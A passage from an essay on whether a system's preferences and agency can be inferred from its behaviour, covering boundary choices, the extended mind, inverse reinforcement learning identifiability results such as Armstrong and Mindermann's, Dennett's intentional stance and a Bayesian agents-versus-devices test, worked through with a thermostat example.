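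The optimal policy is the item on Jiang's list that matters most for preferences. In another of his examples, an agent chooses between two actions, and which one gives a reward of 1 depends on whether the context is A or B. An agent that can see the context always gets 1. An agent that can't see it does best to pick the action rewarded in the likelier context, so its average reward is the probability of that context, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the two contexts are equally likely whatever the agent does, and an observer sees a system get 0.5 on average. The system is doing as well as it can if the boundary denies the agent access to the context, but if the boundary gives the agent access, the system is performing badly or wants something other than the reward. An observer who infers preferences by assuming that a system makes the best choices open to it could therefore reach different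 conclusions from different boundaries.

Jiang rewrites the theory so that it refers to contexts only through the learner's own predictions. A prediction now has to be right on average over the situations that the learner's possible policies would produce, rather than in each context. A further condition ensures that training can find such a prediction. In the first example, the prediction and the average reward are both 0.5, so the guarantee is 0.5 wherever the boundary lies. The new guarantee compares the learner with what it could achieve using the predictions available to it, rather than with an ideal agent that can tell A from B. Jiang doesn't recommend giving up analyses that depend on the boundary, because they are easier to work with.

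His result covers different boundaries around a learner whose possible predictions are already known, so it would not locate a learner in an unlabelled system. But it shows that theorists can sometimes replace a quantity that depends on the boundary with one that doesn't.

### A stick, a notebook and a dial

Abel and colleagues take an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of the person's means of acting and observing. Someone feeling their way across a dark room uses the stick much as they would use a hand, while someone checking it for cracks treats it as an object. The example suggests that a person's boundary can move, but it moves because of what the person is doing, which an observer does not choose.

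In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that part of a person's mind can be outside their skin. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he consulted his notebook. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook mistakenly gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and they hold that his belief is different from Otto's.

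The most common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that one could also describe Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing, and they think the same is true for Otto.

Another common worry, which Parthemore calls cognitive bloat, is that the argument would count far too many things as part of the mind. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, repeats three conditions meant to prevent this. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, its owner must accept its contents more or less automatically, and the contents must be easy to reach when needed. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a book in a home library doesn't, and other people usually don't.

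The main philosophical objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, who argue that the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agree on what they mean. They hold that brain states have meaning of their own, and that thinking must involve meaning of this kind. Clark doubts that the distinction is clear, but he answers on the assumption that it is. He imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. He argues that we would count those pictures as part of the Martians' memory even though the words have only conventional meanings. Adams and Aizawa admit that it is unclear to what extent every state in a thought process needs meaning of its own.

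This reply deals with the objection about meaning, but Adams and Aizawa also object that notebooks and brains work too differently for one science to cover both. Human memory has regular features that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Clark replies that only research can settle whether a common science is possible, and that processes inside the brain may differ from one another just as much. He is right that nobody can rule out such a science in advance, but the objection does suggest that the best boundary depends on what one wants to explain. Someone predicting where Otto will walk should include the notebook, while someone studying how people recall lists should leave it out.

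The dial in the thermostat room can serve as a notebook. If the occupant can never remember which temperature is comfortable, and always checks the dial and trusts it when asked, then by Clark's conditions the setting of 20 degrees is part of what the occupant believes about comfort. If the occupant set the dial a year ago and has not looked at it since, the dial fails the first condition. The heater behaves the same way in both cases, so its behaviour alone can't show whether the dial is part of the occupant's mind.

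### Relative without being arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to them. Velocity is relative but not arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train that is passing a platform at 30 metres per second, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Neither figure is the single true velocity, but a measurement settles the answer once someone has named the frame. At everyday speeds, adding the train's velocity converts the first figure into the second. Some quantities built from velocities are also the same in both frames. For example, the walking passenger moves 1 metre per second faster than a seated passenger in both the train's frame (1 − 0) and the platform's (31 − 30).

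Judgements about goals, like measurements of velocity, can depend on the observer. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, identifies pursuing a goal with a fall in entropy, which happens when many possible starting states lead to a few final ones. Her example is James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment in which a demon controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Eventually all the gas is on the left, wherever the molecules started. An observer who leaves the demon out of the system can say that the gas wants to shrink. If the observer includes the demon, whose memory records where each molecule was, the total entropy stays the same and the goal disappears.

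Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing their borders. But physics determines whether entropy falls for each border in her example. She also explains that observers have reasons to prefer some descriptions. If the demon stops working on weekends, for example, "the gas wants to shrink" becomes a poor prediction, and an observer needs a better model. Her standard for a goal is low, since any local fall in entropy meets it. The air that drifts to the outdoor temperature therefore seems to have a goal too.

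Velocity also has a rule for converting between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Jiang provides something similar for boundaries around a known learner. In the thermostat room, observers who draw different boundaries can still agree that turning the dial to 17 would bring the air to about 17 degrees. But nobody has shown that "something here prefers 20 degrees" holds in every reasonable frame, or given a rule for converting between standards of what counts as a meaningful goal. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. The choice may therefore not be arbitrary, and it is premature for them to call it that.

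Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, offer a test that makes part of the choice a question of fact. They ask which system has a given disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A connected battery, wire and bulb socket are disposed to light any working bulb that someone screws in. No single part or pair of parts has this disposition, so the three together are the smallest system that has it.

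The smallest system with the disposition to warm the room's air whenever it is colder than 19 degrees is the heating system, because the thermostat can't produce heat and the heater can't respond to the temperature. For the disposition to close a contact when the sensor reads less than 19, the smallest system is the thermostat. Once an observer has named a disposition, the physical facts largely determine the boundary, but they leave some choice. The heater also needs electricity, and the observer can count the power station as part of the system or treat the supply as a background condition, as Barack and Jaegle treat the bulb. Further argument is needed to show that either disposition is a preference.

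### Who draws the observer's boundary

Abel and colleagues adapted their definition from Barandiaran and colleagues, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an observer can group things at will. Someone may call a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp a "workplace", although only that person's convenience unites them. But the observer is also an agent. If every agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, the observer needs a second observer, who needs a third, and the explanation never ends.

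This regress is a problem for the view that a system is an agent only because someone regards it as one. Abel and colleagues can avoid it because they make the weaker claim that agency is relative to a frame. A frame is a set of choices that someone could write down and give to a computer program, and it does not need a boundary of its own. Similarly, one can state a passenger's velocity relative to the platform without first stating the platform's velocity relative to something else.

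Samengo argues for the stronger view that purposeful agents don't exist in themselves and that observers construct them. When she applies this to the self, the observer has to be in the same brain as the agent it constructs. She does not claim to know whether the two are identical, whether they overlap, or whether one contains the other, and she admits that she has no finished account of this case.

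One can end the regress by stipulating an observer to start from. *Contextual completeness and a classification scheme for theories* (2015), a work on the foundations of physics, takes a "primary observer" for granted and defines everything else relative to it. That may be enough for doing physics, but it doesn't explain what makes the primary observer an agent. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025), which counts thermostats as observers, proposes that each observer refers to only a finite part of its own states, which keeps self-description finite. However, its definition of an observer already includes having a boundary, so it assumes what it would need to explain to answer the regress objection.

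Barandiaran and colleagues instead require an agent to produce its own boundary. A living cell makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the reactions that make those molecules. The cell is therefore separate from its surroundings whether or not anyone is watching. An agent's norms must also be its own. Conditions can be good or bad for a cell without a designer to judge them, because some keep its reactions going and others stop them. A bacterium that steers towards food meets all their requirements. A kitten being warmed by its mother benefits from the warmth but does not count as the agent of the warming, because the mother causes it.

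By this standard the heating system isn't an agent. It did not produce its casing or wiring, and its survival does not depend on keeping the room at 20 degrees. The occupant is an agent, but resembles the kitten while the heater warms the room. These verdicts are close to common sense and don't require an observer to draw the boundary. But a theorist still has to argue that a system must produce itself to have preferences. An artificial system that people build and repair could still compare outcomes and choose between them, and the regress objection gives no reason to deny that it has preferences.

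In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) separate the question of who draws the boundary from what starts an act. They think an act can be attributed to a cause inside the system, but only after someone has distinguished the inside from the outside. In the thermostat room, falling air temperature makes the heater come on. That cause is outside the thermostat but inside the heated room, so whether the system starts its own action depends on whether the candidate system is the thermostat or the room.

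## Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Suppose the candidate is the thermostat and everyone agrees on its boundary. Suppose also that an observer knows the thermostat's complete policy: what it would do at every temperature and dial setting, including those that never occur. The observer could predict the result of any experiment on the thermostat, but might still not know what it prefers, or whether it prefers anything.

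Two research traditions try to infer preferences from behaviour. In economics, those who use Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference assume that people choose rationally and infer their preferences from their choices. The corresponding method in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function behind a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to teach machines by demonstration and to find out which reward function a natural system is optimising. Wentworth's program would have to do something similar for each subsystem it found.

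Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and show that the two have arrived at much the same mathematics. In the largest published application of these methods they know of, a team used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the team had to assume that travellers mostly choose routes that serve their preferences.

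### What an optimal agent reveals

A simple model of a room with a thermostat shows how much that assumption contributes. The room is either cold or warm, and the thermostat can heat or stay off. Heating a cold room makes it warm by the next step. A cold room stays cold without heat, and a warm room stays warm either way. The thermostat's policy is to heat when the room is cold and stay off when it is warm.

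Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give, the condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward in each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows the policy, and P_a gives them when it always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a state at least as valuable as any other action would.

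Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for each step in a warm room and 0 for each step in a cold one. A warm room is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a cold room is worth 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9. When the room is cold, heating leads to a state worth 10 and staying off leads to one worth 9, so heating is better. When the room is warm, both actions lead to a state worth 10, so staying off is as good as heating. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward.

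If the reward for warmth is −1 instead, a warm room is worth −10 and a cold one −9. Heating then leads to the worse state, so the condition fails. An observer who assumes the thermostat acts optimally can therefore rule out a preference for cold.

But the observer still can't rule out a reward of zero in every state, since that reward turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. As Amin and Singh point out, further experiments don't help, because this reward makes every policy optimal in every environment. A method that always recognised indifference would also sometimes misjudge an agent that wants warmth, because an indifferent agent may happen to act in exactly the same way. Amin and Singh's standard of success therefore ignores the case of an indifferent agent.

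They also set aside the scale and zero point, which are as arbitrary for rewards as for utilities. A better experiment can remove the remaining ambiguity. For example, suppose the room can also be hot, and the thermostat never heats it beyond warm. Its policy doesn't show whether it ranks hot above cold. Its behaviour in a second room, where it can reach only hot or cold, would show which it ranks higher. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover everything about the reward except its scale and zero point, if the agent is optimal and not indifferent.

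### The planner and the reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. People forget things, hold false beliefs and make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent the second of these unknowns with a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, and the observer's task is to find the right compatible pair. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly.

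Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the policy already specifies what the agent would do in them. A person's statements about what they want don't help either, because making a statement is an action, and some planner would produce the same statements from any reward function, including one that makes them false.

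Three simple pairs of planner and reward function fit any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The indifferent planner follows the policy regardless of reward, so the reward can be zero. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and it fits if the reward is 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it fits if the reward is -1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other.

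The table gives these pairs for the thermostat, followed by two that look more like ordinary explanations. The planner that "acts well" maximises total future reward, and the one that "acts perfectly badly" minimises it. Both planners choose "off" when the two actions yield the same total.

| Planner | Reward: heat when cold | Off when cold | Heat when warm | Off when warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
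| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Acts well (wants warmth) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acts perfectly badly (wants the opposite) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

All five pairs produce heat in a cold room and no heat in a warm one. In the last pair, a warm room is worth −10 and a cold one −9, as before, and the planner always takes the worst action. In a cold room, the worst action is to heat, so it heats. In a warm room, both actions are equally bad, so it stays off. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R). The two minus signs cancel, so we cannot tell from any observation of the thermostat whether they are there.

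Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly someone trying to help could do because of this ignorance. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

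For example, suppose a helper controls the heater for one step in a cold room. The occupant's reward is either 1 for warm and −1 for cold, or the reverse. If the helper heats the room and the occupant wanted it cold, the reward is −1 when it could have been 1, so the regret is 2, the worst possible. Leaving the heater off carries the same risk. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected reward is 0 and the expected regret is 1 under either reward function, which is the lowest expected regret the helper can guarantee.

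This bound concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the helper would usually do badly. Calculating how well the helper would do on average requires assigning probabilities to the possible planners, and observing behaviour doesn't provide those probabilities.

### Why simplicity does not solve the problem

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule might seem to favour "wants warmth and acts well" over its strange competitors. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

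The argument starts from the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with the policy, whatever it is. A program that produces this pair needs only one more instruction to apply the planner to the reward and obtain the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy planner, for example, the program searches for the largest number in a list and compares each action with what the policy prescribes. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Two extra minus signs turn any pair into its negative, so the negative is about equally complex.

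"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Switching between any two languages changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but for some pairs of languages this amount is arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions add no more than some constant c that seems intuitively low enough. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

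The parts of this argument are not equally well established. Theorem 1 and the claim that the degenerate pairs fit the behaviour hold exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that the degenerate pairs have nearly minimal complexity, but the proof assumes a choice of c and a language that meets it. They describe the general versions of these results as semi-formal. They only conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

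One argument for the conjecture comes from the details of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such bias, while the degenerate pairs omit them all. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and sometimes from one day to the next, so choosing a pair seems to require information that is not in the policy. Despite long effort, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases.

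These considerations show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than every other way of producing the same behaviour. If human brains work by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for human behaviour might contain that planner and those goals. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Even a slight difference could matter, because the usual prior halves a program's probability for every additional bit, which makes a pair that needs ten extra bits about a thousand times less probable.

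The negative pair is harder to exclude. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, and neither description is longer. "Minimise the number of cold steps" describes a sensible thermostat if the number is a cost, but a thermostat that wants cold and acts as badly as it can if the number is a reward. Both readings use the same program, so we can't choose between them by picking the simpler one.

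Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward doesn't exclude it either, because its reward of zero is as simple as a reward can be. Limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture could still pass, such as a pair whose planner ignores the reward in some states and is greedy in the rest.

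Armstrong argues in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that this reasoning does not undermine physics, even though many combinations of laws and initial conditions also fit everything that happens. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any evidence against the angels would also be evidence against relativity, so either theory can be used to make predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI system that tries to satisfy those preferences could act very differently depending on which account it uses.

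### Adding assumptions about the planner

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour. One is that agents don't pursue the worst outcome by their own standards. Adding it would rule out the interpretation that the thermostat wants cold but always takes the worst action for getting it.

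Much of the technical literature assumes a particular kind of planner and examines how much behaviour then reveals about the reward. A common assumption is that the agent chooses noisily, taking each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Mistakes then carry information, because the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even unlimited data of this kind fix the reward only up to a state-dependent potential. For any function h of the state, adding γh(next state) − h(present state) to every reward, where γ is the discount factor, leaves the behaviour unchanged. Over a whole history the discounted additions cancel, except for the value of h at the start, which the agent can't affect.

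*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that one of the rewards that fit is the logarithm of the probability of each action. If a noisy thermostat heats a cold room 90 per cent of the time, this reward is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for heating and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for staying off. It reproduces the behaviour exactly but contains no preference for warmth. Like the greedy pair, it rewards the thermostat for doing what it does anyway.

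*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) simulates an agent with ten states and five actions. An algorithm given the agent's full policy and a complete description of the environment found a reward that closely reproduced the policy but was not the true one. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper also proves that observing a noisily rational agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant.

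Several results weaken the assumption about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning and assumes only that its average loss from mistakes eventually vanishes. In general, its behaviour then reveals only the action it prefers in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows every observed agent to be suboptimal, but requires a stated limit on how far each falls short of optimal behaviour. A strict enough limit would exclude an agent that always takes the worst action by its own preferences.

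*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Armstrong and Mindermann's for people who compare two options at a time. In its model, the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

β(v_i − v_j) + η,

where v_i and v_j are the values of the options, β is the attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a pull towards a default. Suppose the occupant chooses 20 degrees over 17 about 73 per cent of the time, which makes the log-odds 1. Perhaps 20 degrees is better by 1 and there is no default. Or perhaps 17 degrees is better by 1, and habit pulls towards 20 with a strength of 2. With β equal to 1, both accounts give log-odds of 1, and collecting more choices of the same kind will never separate them. If someone assumes that there are no defaults, the choices do show which option is better. They still don't show by how much, because a small difference with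 close attention looks the same as a large difference with little.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because each assumes a restriction on the planner. That restriction is unlikely to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology, so any practical model will contain errors. They work out which errors each of the standard models can tolerate. In experiments they cite, the wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a better model reduced them.

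For humans, then, an imperfect assumption may be good enough, and psychology can improve it. It is less clear what would justify an assumption for an unlabelled physical system. A thermostat's designer could explain that the device is meant to keep people warm, but Wentworth's program receives only the physics.

### Looking inside the system

Two systems with the same policy can produce it in different ways, so an observer might learn more by looking inside them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat it only if he holds a pair of tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Two exactly opposite reward functions could lead her to do so. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has judged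 from his confidence that he will.

Her algorithm could show whether she wants money or wants Bob to win. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she seems to want Bob to win. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the variables in a brain are not labelled. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would also want a function from brain states to beliefs and preferences. Attempts to define such a function raise further problems.

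As the example shows, the theorem establishes that behaviour doesn't determine preferences, but not that there is no fact about them. In the 2019 exchange, Armstrong made the stronger claim that there is no definite fact about what humans want until someone adds assumptions. That claim needs a further argument that facts about a person's internal workings couldn't settle what that person wants either.

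We learn less by opening the thermostat. The dial's position is somewhat like a goal, because it can change while the rest of the mechanism stays the same. But no part of the device calculates how good a warm room would be, so the mechanism is consistent with both a thermostat that wants warmth and one that wants cold but acts badly.

### Accepting behavioural equivalence

A theorist can also deny that the competing pairs describe different preferences. On this view, the thermostat's preference is just a pattern in its behaviour, so "wants warmth and acts well" and "wants the opposite and acts perfectly badly" describe the same fact. The theorem then doesn't count against the view, because it shows only that this fact has many descriptions.

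Philosophers of economics have long disputed the same issue. Mentalists hold that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a choice alone doesn't reveal a preference. Franz Dietrich and Christian List compare preferences to electrons, which scientists accept because successful theories refer to them, even though nobody observes them directly. They also reject explaining choices by brain processes instead of mental states, so their mentalism supports looking for preferences behind behaviour but doesn't require finding them in the anatomy.

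Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference against the objection about beliefs. She concedes that economists must take some account of how people understand their options, but argues that preferences themselves can still be patterns of choice.

Suppose the occupant comes home to a cold room and turns the dial to 30, thinking this will warm the room to 20 sooner. The heater runs at the same rate at either setting. Someone who looked only at the dial would conclude that the occupant prefers 30 degrees to 20. Hausman can say that the occupant prefers 20 and has a false belief about heaters. Thoma's concession lets her describe the chosen option as "the setting that seems to reach 20 soonest", which also gives a sensible answer. But describing the option this way requires knowing what the occupant believes, which we can't learn from the movement of the dial alone.

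An economist who wants to predict how much electricity people will use may do equally well with any of the equivalent accounts. But someone who wants to help the occupant needs to know which choices were mistakes. Insulating the walls would help an occupant who wants to be warm, while removing the heater would help one who wants to be cold and keeps choosing badly. Armstrong's objection to behavioural equivalence is strongest here, because accounts that predict the same behaviour have different implications for what would be good for the occupant. The objection is much weaker for the thermostat, since nobody has shown that either change would leave it better or worse off.

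## Preferences as the best explanation of a system

When several accounts of a system fit its behaviour equally well, an observer can choose the one that makes the system easiest to predict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett bases his theory of belief and desire on this idea. He holds that a system has them if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent. Wentworth's program could make such predictions about each subsystem and check how often they came true. Several researchers have tried to express this test mathematically.

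### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means working out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many parts for it to be practical. The player could instead take the design stance, which means ignoring what the parts are made of and assuming that each does its job. Someone who knows the program can then follow its instructions to find the move, provided nothing has broken. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and wants to win, working out the most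 rational move, and expecting the computer to make it.

An observer who takes the intentional stance must decide which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett recommends attributing the beliefs the system ought to have, given what it has been exposed to, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For creatures on an unknown planet, an observer could start by attributing desires for whatever would help them survive and reproduce, assuming that natural selection had designed them well. Dennett admits that these attributions are circular, since the observer uses desires to work out beliefs and beliefs to work out desires. The creatures' needs, their regular behaviour and the assumption of good design still constrain what the observer can attribute.

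The observer assumes from the start that the thermostat is rational, which rules out the interpretation that it wants cold and always acts against that preference. But a thermostat has no need to survive, so the observer must learn its purpose from another source, most likely its designer. The observer must also have chosen which object to predict.

The stance also works on many things that few people would call agents. Dennett applies it to clams and to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, a description that was useful for protecting a water pump. Dennett defines a true believer as a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy, but he gives no figure for how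 much prediction is enough.

The philosopher Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a condition that could exclude the simplest cases. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sensory inputs, and Bennett doubts that these episodes share any physiological feature that is absent from the animal's other behaviour. "It wants food" groups them together, so it adds information that a physiological description would leave out. The occupant of the cold room meets this condition, because putting on a jumper, shutting a window and turning the dial involve quite different movements. The thermostat does badly, because the same mechanism closes the switch every time and already explains what the closings have in common.

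Dennett's two papers differ in how much they emphasize the need for an observer. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that the choice of stance is practical. In 1981 he called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon that one can discern only by adopting that predictive strategy. He compared this to astrology, saying that if some people's lives followed their horoscopes, that would be a fact about those people, even though only someone who used astrology would notice it.

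### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to choose between the physical and intentional stances. For a system whose inputs and outputs are already known, they record what it does and calculate the probability that it is an agent rather than a device.

A device is a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and gives probabilities for the next output. An agent has a utility function, and its outputs follow from working out which actions would serve that function best in its environment. To allow for mistakes, the model has the agent take one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Each class contains many hypotheses, so the probability of the observed outputs y, given the inputs x, is a weighted average over the class:

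M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x) for devices d

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x) for utility functions u

The weights w are the prior probabilities within each class, and π_u averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. If agents and devices are equally probable to begin with, then

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but supposing that it might "want to reach the ground" does not. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is a reactive device with a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, yet "it wants to win" is a short description. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

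They tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal is one of the balloons. Under each device hypothesis, the triangle responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each class of hypotheses assigned to those moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

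| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.01 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.01 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | above 0.99 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 0.99 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | above 0.99 |
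| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The straight path's difference of 6.85 makes the agent hypotheses about 940 times as probable as the device hypotheses. The detour to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a system without a goal would be unlikely to get there even by a poor route.

Several of these results depend on which hypotheses the experimenters included. The triangle that changes its mind gets a figure of 30.30 under a model in which agents can switch goals. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, their figure rises to 92.14 and the triangle is classified as a device. "It wants to avoid walls" might explain the triangle that turns at walls, but the test included no agent with that goal. For the random triangle, a hypothesis that every move is equally likely would score 100 · ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better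 than either class. The calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability of a device because it must divide all the probability between the two classes.

### Ten correct actions by a thermostat

Suppose an observer watches the thermostat ten times. The room is cold five times, and the thermostat heats it. The room is warm the other five times, and the thermostat stays off. One hypothesis is that the thermostat wants the room at the set temperature and takes the right action 95 per cent of the time. Under this hypothesis, the probability of the ten actions is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If the thermostat switched at random, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. The evidence therefore favours the goal over random switching by about 600 to one.

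But a lookup table with two entries, "cold: heat" and "warm: off", and the same error rate also gives the ten actions a probability of 0.60. The actions therefore don't change the relative probability of the two hypotheses. If the two started out equally probable, each ends with a probability of almost exactly a half. If the observer halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its description, and the goal takes three fewer bits to describe than the table, the goal is eight times as probable as the table before and after the ten actions, and would still be after a thousand more correct ones.

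The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for the grid seem to give a more definite answer. Their devices don't have a fixed error rate. Instead, the calculation averages over every possible probability p of heating in each situation. The average probability of five correct actions in a cold room is the integral of p⁵ from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The same holds for a warm room, so M_d = 1/6 · 1/6 = 1/36. An agent has only one unknown error rate for both situations. If its goal is the set temperature, the average is the integral of (1 − ε)¹⁰, so M_g = 1/11. The probability of an agent is therefore

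(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47 ≈ 0.77.

After 100 correct actions, half of them in each situation, the probability rises to 0.96. It rises because the table has two unknown rates and the agent has one, so the table's penalty for its extra flexibility grows. The increase therefore has little to do with goals. If we replace the table with a device that follows the rule "heat when cold, otherwise stay off" and has a single unknown error rate, M_d is also 1/11 and the probability returns to a half.

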